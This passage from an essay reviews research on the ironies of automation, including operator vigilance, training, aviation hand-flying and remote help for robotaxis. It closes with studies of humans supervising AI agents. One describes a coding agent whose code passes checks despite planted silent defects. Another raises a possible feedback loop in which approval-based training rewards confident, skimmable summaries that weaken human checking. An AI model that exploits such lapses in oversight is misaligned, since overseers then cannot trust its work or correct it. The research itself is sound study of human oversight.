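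The students reacted considerably faster when steering than when watching. Wickens and Kessel described them as only slightly less accurate when steering, using a measure that takes false alarms into account. The detection rates differ more. With no extra task, the students caught an average of 48 percent of the failures when steering and 69 percent when watching.

Wickens and Kessel suggested that people who steer can feel a change through their hands as they adapt to it. But adapting also reduces the error on the screen, which makes the change harder to see. A human controller can therefore hide a fault much as an autopilot does. Wickens and Kessel mention an earlier report of people who adapted successfully to a change without detecting it.

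Previous studies had contradicted each other. L. R. Young found in 1969 that monitors took two to five times as long as active controllers to detect a failure. Ephrath found in 1975 that monitors missed fewer failures and reacted sooner in a simulated landing, which he attributed largely to the workload of flying. Consistent with this, Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found that workload was highest for pilots who were flying and lowest for those who were monitoring. But when Wickens and Kessel gave their students a second task, steering still led to faster detection. They thought the type of failure explained the conflict better. Young had changed how the system responded, which a person can feel, whereas Ephrath's failures slowly pushed the aircraft off its path.

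Bainbridge knew that the evidence was mixed. She reported that in Ephrath and Young's *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (1981), performance was better under manual control when there was a single loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She inferred that computer help is most useful when workload is high.

A later experiment with 18 people favours active control more clearly. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, found that controllers detected changes faster and more accurately than monitors. Practice at controlling also improved people's monitoring, while practice at monitoring did not improve their control. This supports Bainbridge's concern that automated plants rely on skills their operators gained by running them manually. The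 1982 experiment provides little evidence about long watches. In the 1977 experiment, several failures occurred in each trial of two and a half minutes.

### Supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar difficulty among people who supervise AI agents. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the researchers' automatic checks in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

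Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the compulsory check. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work, which resembles copying numbers into a log. In 35 cases the participant produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those 35 did not recognize what it meant.

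In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero, without reading the code. Participants resolved 75 percent of the defects in this task, but only 8 percent in the hardest one. To think of even a simple check, the supervisor needs some idea of what could go wrong. Self-rated beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these groups had only six and seven people.

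Success also seemed to make people less careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants did better in the second half of the experiment, after seeing how their earlier solutions had fared. Feedback had also helped Mackworth's observers, but here the improvement could also have come from practice.

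These were short laboratory tasks with planted defects, and at least one participant said the work felt too unimportant to check carefully. The agent also made a mistake in four of the six tasks, so its failures were not rare. People may check less when errors are rare, but this experiment can't show how much less.

### Boring but responsible

Skilled operators know that they can take over from the machine if they have to. Without that assurance, Bainbridge wrote, monitoring is one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires.

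Bainbridge tells an anecdote about a plant where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. She did not say why. They may have been bored or wanted to stay in practice. Either way, their behaviour was the opposite of the passive trust that people usually fear from operators of automatic systems.

Skill also gives workers status, both at work and outside it. Bainbridge thought that operators whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring would find the change hard to accept, and would insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status the work no longer justified. She offered no data on pay.

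Bainbridge's evidence on stress and health came from a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, which correlated features of control systems with how operators said they felt. Operators reported less stress and better health where information about the process was coherent and the process was complex and controllable. They reported more stress and poorer health where the process changed fast or where they often had to take actions they could not make directly at the controls. A sense of achievement was correlated with controllability, a well-designed interface and a rich pattern of activities.

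These are correlations, and healthier operators may be more likely to get the complex jobs or to stay in them. The results also aren't evidence against automation itself, because a process counted as controllable whether people controlled it by hand or adequate automatic equipment did.

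## Does more automation demand more of the people who remain?

Bainbridge's general claim was that as control systems become more advanced, the operator's contribution "may be" all the more crucial. Some later writers leave out the "may". Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), for example, in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, report her as claiming that the contribution "would be" more crucial. Bainbridge also argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. She called it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, where people seldom have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

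### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Bainbridge's argument supports "more crucial" only in the sense that each intervention is harder, because the operator is out of practice and something has already gone wrong. She did not argue that people do more work in total or that the whole system is less safe, and she neither added up the work nor compared accident rates. She concluded only that automation does not "necessarily" remove the difficulties.

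Suppose a plant has 100 upsets a year, and an operator running it by hand successfully handles 99 percent of them. Engineers then automate the plant, so only two upsets a year reach the operator, who is now out of practice.

| Plant | Upsets reaching the operator each year | Success rate | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by hand | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| Automated, rusty operator | 2 | 80% | 0.4 |
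| Automated, very rusty operator | 2 | 50% | 1 |
| Automated, well-trained operator | 2 | 95% | 0.1 |

With the rusty operator, an upset is 20 times as likely to end in failure as it was under manual control, but the plant has fewer than half as many failures. Automation makes this plant less safe only if the operator's success rate falls below 50 percent. The calculation treats all failures as equally serious. It also leaves out accidents that automation causes, such as the one in which a device feathered the propeller of a healthy engine.

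Automation can increase or reduce the operator's total work. If each upset takes ten minutes by hand, the manual operator spends nearly 17 hours a year on them. With automation, the operator might handle only two difficult upsets a year, each lasting an hour. But if that operator is out of practice and also needs 20 hours a year in a simulator, the total rises to 22 hours.

Operators at the most reliable plants may need the most training to stay competent, but each hour of it prevents fewer failures, a complication of the final irony that Bainbridge did not discuss. Raising the success rate from 80 to 95 percent prevents 0.3 failures a year at this plant, but would prevent only 0.015 a year if an upset reached the operator once in ten years. The training may still be worthwhile at a nuclear power station, where a single failure could be disastrous.

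A 2010 pipeline rupture near Marshall, Michigan, illustrates how hard a rare intervention can be. According to Strauch, alarms reached the control room in Edmonton, Canada, almost immediately. The operators thought they had a gap in the flow, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills, and they kept that diagnosis for more than 17 hours. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the break. The supervisors they called in also misread the alarms. Bainbridge had warned that supervisors who don't keep up their own knowledge and skills can't take over either. But one accident can't show how often control rooms get such diagnoses right, or whether less automation would have helped.

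### The accident record

Airliners have become much safer since 1983, while their cockpits have become more automated. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement, because it makes routine procedures more precise and leaves fewer opportunities for error. This is a good objection to the claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall.

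The long decline in accidents does not refute Bainbridge, because emergencies can become harder to handle while accidents become rarer. The same bulletin warns that continuous use of automatic flight systems could weaken pilots' ability to fly by hand, but it gives no accident rates. Engines, weather forecasts and training have also improved, so we can't tell from the decline how much automation contributed. Nor can we tell from Strauch's list of accidents that fit Bainbridge's argument, since it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented.

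### The lumberjack dispute

Experiments can test more directly whether people cope worse when a more capable machine fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 18 experiments varying how much of a task the machine did. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned, but they were less aware of what was going on and performed worse when it failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

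Few of those experiments used real operators in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert crews in a nuclear plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures either manually or with a computer system that offered three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and they had better situation awareness on the researchers' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

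In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the valve had failed but the computer system had not, so the experiment never tested what happens when people lose the automation they rely on. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings did show the predicted trend towards being out of the loop.

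Three of the four people who wrote this reply had worked on the 2014 meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result, but their point about the valve is convincing. The simulator study suggests that a working computer aid does not stop skilled crews from handling a fault in the plant, but it did not test what happens when the aid itself fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how far the effect applies to real workplaces. The meta-analysis also can't show whether more automation makes a system less safe overall, because it compares how people perform after a machine has failed, not how often machines fail.

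### Training for faults nobody has seen

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and told them to provide simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, such as how slowly the tank warms after the valve opens. Learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic simulator, which she considered a necessary cost. Simple pictures of the control panel can teach operators to recognize some faults, but not faults that show up only as changes over time.

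Engineers cannot program a simulator with a fault they have not foreseen, and they may not know how the plant would behave in a foreseen fault that has never happened. Bainbridge therefore wanted trainers to teach general strategies, using rare events that the trainers knew about but the trainees did not. At the tank, a trainer could secretly make the thermometer drift and see whether the trainee checks steam use. The habit of cross-checking might then help with other faults. It may be hard to teach, though, because airline pilots in the study by Casner and colleagues who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than others.

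Written procedures cannot cover every situation either, so managers expect operators to notice and fill the gaps. Bainbridge thought it "ironic to train operators in following instructions" and then depend on them for intelligence.

Hollnagel and Dekker take this criticism much further. They argue that human factors engineers use training, procedures, design and automation to suppress variation in how people work, although systems depend on that variation to function. One of their examples is a 1996 study of anaesthetic teams using a new patient monitor. Before each procedure, the staff went through an elaborate set-up they had devised to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, though the designers had not planned for it.

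The example shows why designers should watch people work before writing rules for them. But variation can also be dangerous. The officer on the *Crown Princess* varied his steering a great deal, while Bainbridge's experienced operators stood out for smooth control with few actions. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay within acceptable limits, but give no rule for telling a useful improvisation from a harmful one before the outcome is known.

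### Flying by hand on purpose

Aviation regulators now recommend something close to Bainbridge's hands-on period. In the United States, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency lists as active, asks airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, occasionally for a whole departure or arrival and potentially for an entire flight. The captain decides when conditions are suitable. *Flightpath Management* advises against fixed quotas of manual flying unless scientific evidence supports them. It also warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not reveal a pilot's skill, and suggests less predictable ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual automatic aids.

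EASA's June 2025 bulletin is more cautious. It encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on scheduled flights. EASA notes that the American guidance allows for extensive manual flight, but it asks for a careful assessment of the conditions first. Neither document is binding, and EASA decided that the concern did not justify a mandatory safety directive.

Airlines differ widely in how much manual flying they allow. According to EASA, some European operators require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. In an industry survey that Halldale reported in December 2025, every European respondent said its pilots practised manual flying both in simulators and on scheduled flights, which is hard to reconcile with EASA's description. The survey covered only 22 or 23 airlines worldwide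 (the article gives both figures), and airlines interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62 percent of respondents to an airline association's survey said their airline did not allow and support unrestricted manual flying, according to a paper published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Some restrictions may be sensible, such as a ban on manual flying in crowded airspace.

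Pilots may avoid practising manual flying even where airlines permit it. Comments in the survey that Halldale reported describe pilots who fear that an untidy manual approach will show up in the airline's flight data monitoring. EASA recommends using the same monitoring to check how manual flying affects precision. If an airline reprimands pilots for small deviations, they will probably practise less, and the data will show fewer deviations.

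Practice can also reveal a weakness that automation hides. Strauch describes a captain who failed two qualifying flight examinations, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and passed each on the second attempt. After that, he usually let the autopilot fly such approaches. In 1994, near Columbus, Ohio, the autopilot held the correct path in cloud and snow, but the speed was under manual control, and the captain let it fall until the aircraft stalled and crashed.

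The main American pilots' union also urges regular hand-flying, as FLYING's *Union Urges ‘Back-to-Basics’ Approach to Pilot Skills* reports. It is campaigning against single-pilot airliners, so it has an interest in stressing what pilots contribute.

### Computers that help a person stay in control

Training is meant to preserve skills that operators no longer use on the job. Bainbridge also considered keeping the person in control and having the computer help, so that the person would use those skills every day. She saw promise in this but found difficulties with every form of help.

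An operator who follows a computer's advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence of actions alone, and gets no practice in thinking. If the advice is just to turn a valve, the computer might as well turn it. Computers can also catch mistakes, and Bainbridge generally preferred that they check the effects of an action rather than each step, because operators can reach the same result in different ways. At the tank, the computer could block any change that would overheat the liquid, whatever steps the operator took.

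A display that is ideal for normal running may hide the early signs of a fault. Bainbridge also wondered whether a very clear display would teach the operator enough, since memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have to think about its meaning. If a screen shows that scale has built up on the steam coil, the operator doesn't have to infer it from the valve position and may not learn how the two are connected. She presented this as speculation and accepted that such displays help people react quickly. Shen and Tamkin's finding that programmers learned less with an AI assistant is consistent with her concern, though they studied a tool that did the work rather than a clearer display.

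The studies Bainbridge cited on sharing work between people and computers gave mixed results. Johannsen and Rouse found in 1981 that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. They suggested that the autopilot then freed the pilots to think. In 1972, H. W. Sinaiko observed that people let a computer do most of the work of assigning tasks when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy, which is the opposite of what a designer would want from a computer meant to relieve busy people. Bainbridge also stressed that operators must know which tasks the computer is handling, or a task may go undone because the operator and the computer have each left it to the other.

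### Taxis without drivers

A designer could try to avoid these difficulties by removing the operator. Bainbridge expected cost and public opinion to prevent this. Passengers now ride in taxis with nobody at the wheel, which partly contradicts her prediction, but the companies still employ people to help remotely. At Waymo, staff respond to requests from the driving software in certain situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

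On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

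This could have happened even if every request was easy. If a team can answer 600 requests in an hour and 1,000 arrive, 400 are still waiting when the hour ends. The earlier plant example assumed that upsets came one at a time, but a common cause can send many of them to the same few people at once. Waymo did not disclose how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited.

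Some cases were probably harder. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have needed to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance deals with each car separately.

Waymo is responding with more automation, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark signals more decisively, presumably with fewer confirmation requests to staff. This should help in the next power cut, but it leaves staff with less practice at handling one. The episode supports Bainbridge's expectation that people would remain involved, though Waymo says it introduced the requests out of caution during early deployment and is now reducing its reliance on them.

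### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using and supervising agents weakens the judgement, attention and expertise that supervision requires.

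They summarize Bainbridge's irony as the claim that the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness degrade. Bainbridge did write that skills fade without use and that people may become more crucial as systems advance, but she did not write that skills fade in proportion to what the machine can do. She also attributed the loss of skill to a lack of practice, not to supervision itself. On her account, an operator who monitors for most of a shift and runs the plant by hand for the rest could stay skilled. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that supervisors regularly do their underlying work without AI.

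The main addition Mitchell and colleagues make to Bainbridge's argument is a feedback loop, which they describe as possible but have not measured. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If a tired supervisor approves any plan that reads well, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful checking less likely next time. The automatic controllers Bainbridge wrote about did not learn from their operators' approval.

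Two of their remedies have problems that Bainbridge had already raised. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor notices, but this risks the loss of trust that she expected from artificial failures. Telling supervisors about the tests might reduce that problem. They also suggest that supervisors record their own decision before seeing the agent's. This should make supervisors less likely to defer to the agent, but it adds work, which was also the problem with the computer aid in Ephrath's study.

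Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference is real, but their evidence of decline relies partly on people's own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither shows that supervising agents for months makes someone worse at supervising them.

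Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but they argue that tired people seldom read explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it offers one. Employers have to change the job as well, because no interface gives a supervisor a rest break or enough expertise. This fits the vigilance experiments, where breaks helped.

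The last view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that current regulations require human oversight. They also doubt that training on users' ratings would be enough, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these discourage them from checking.
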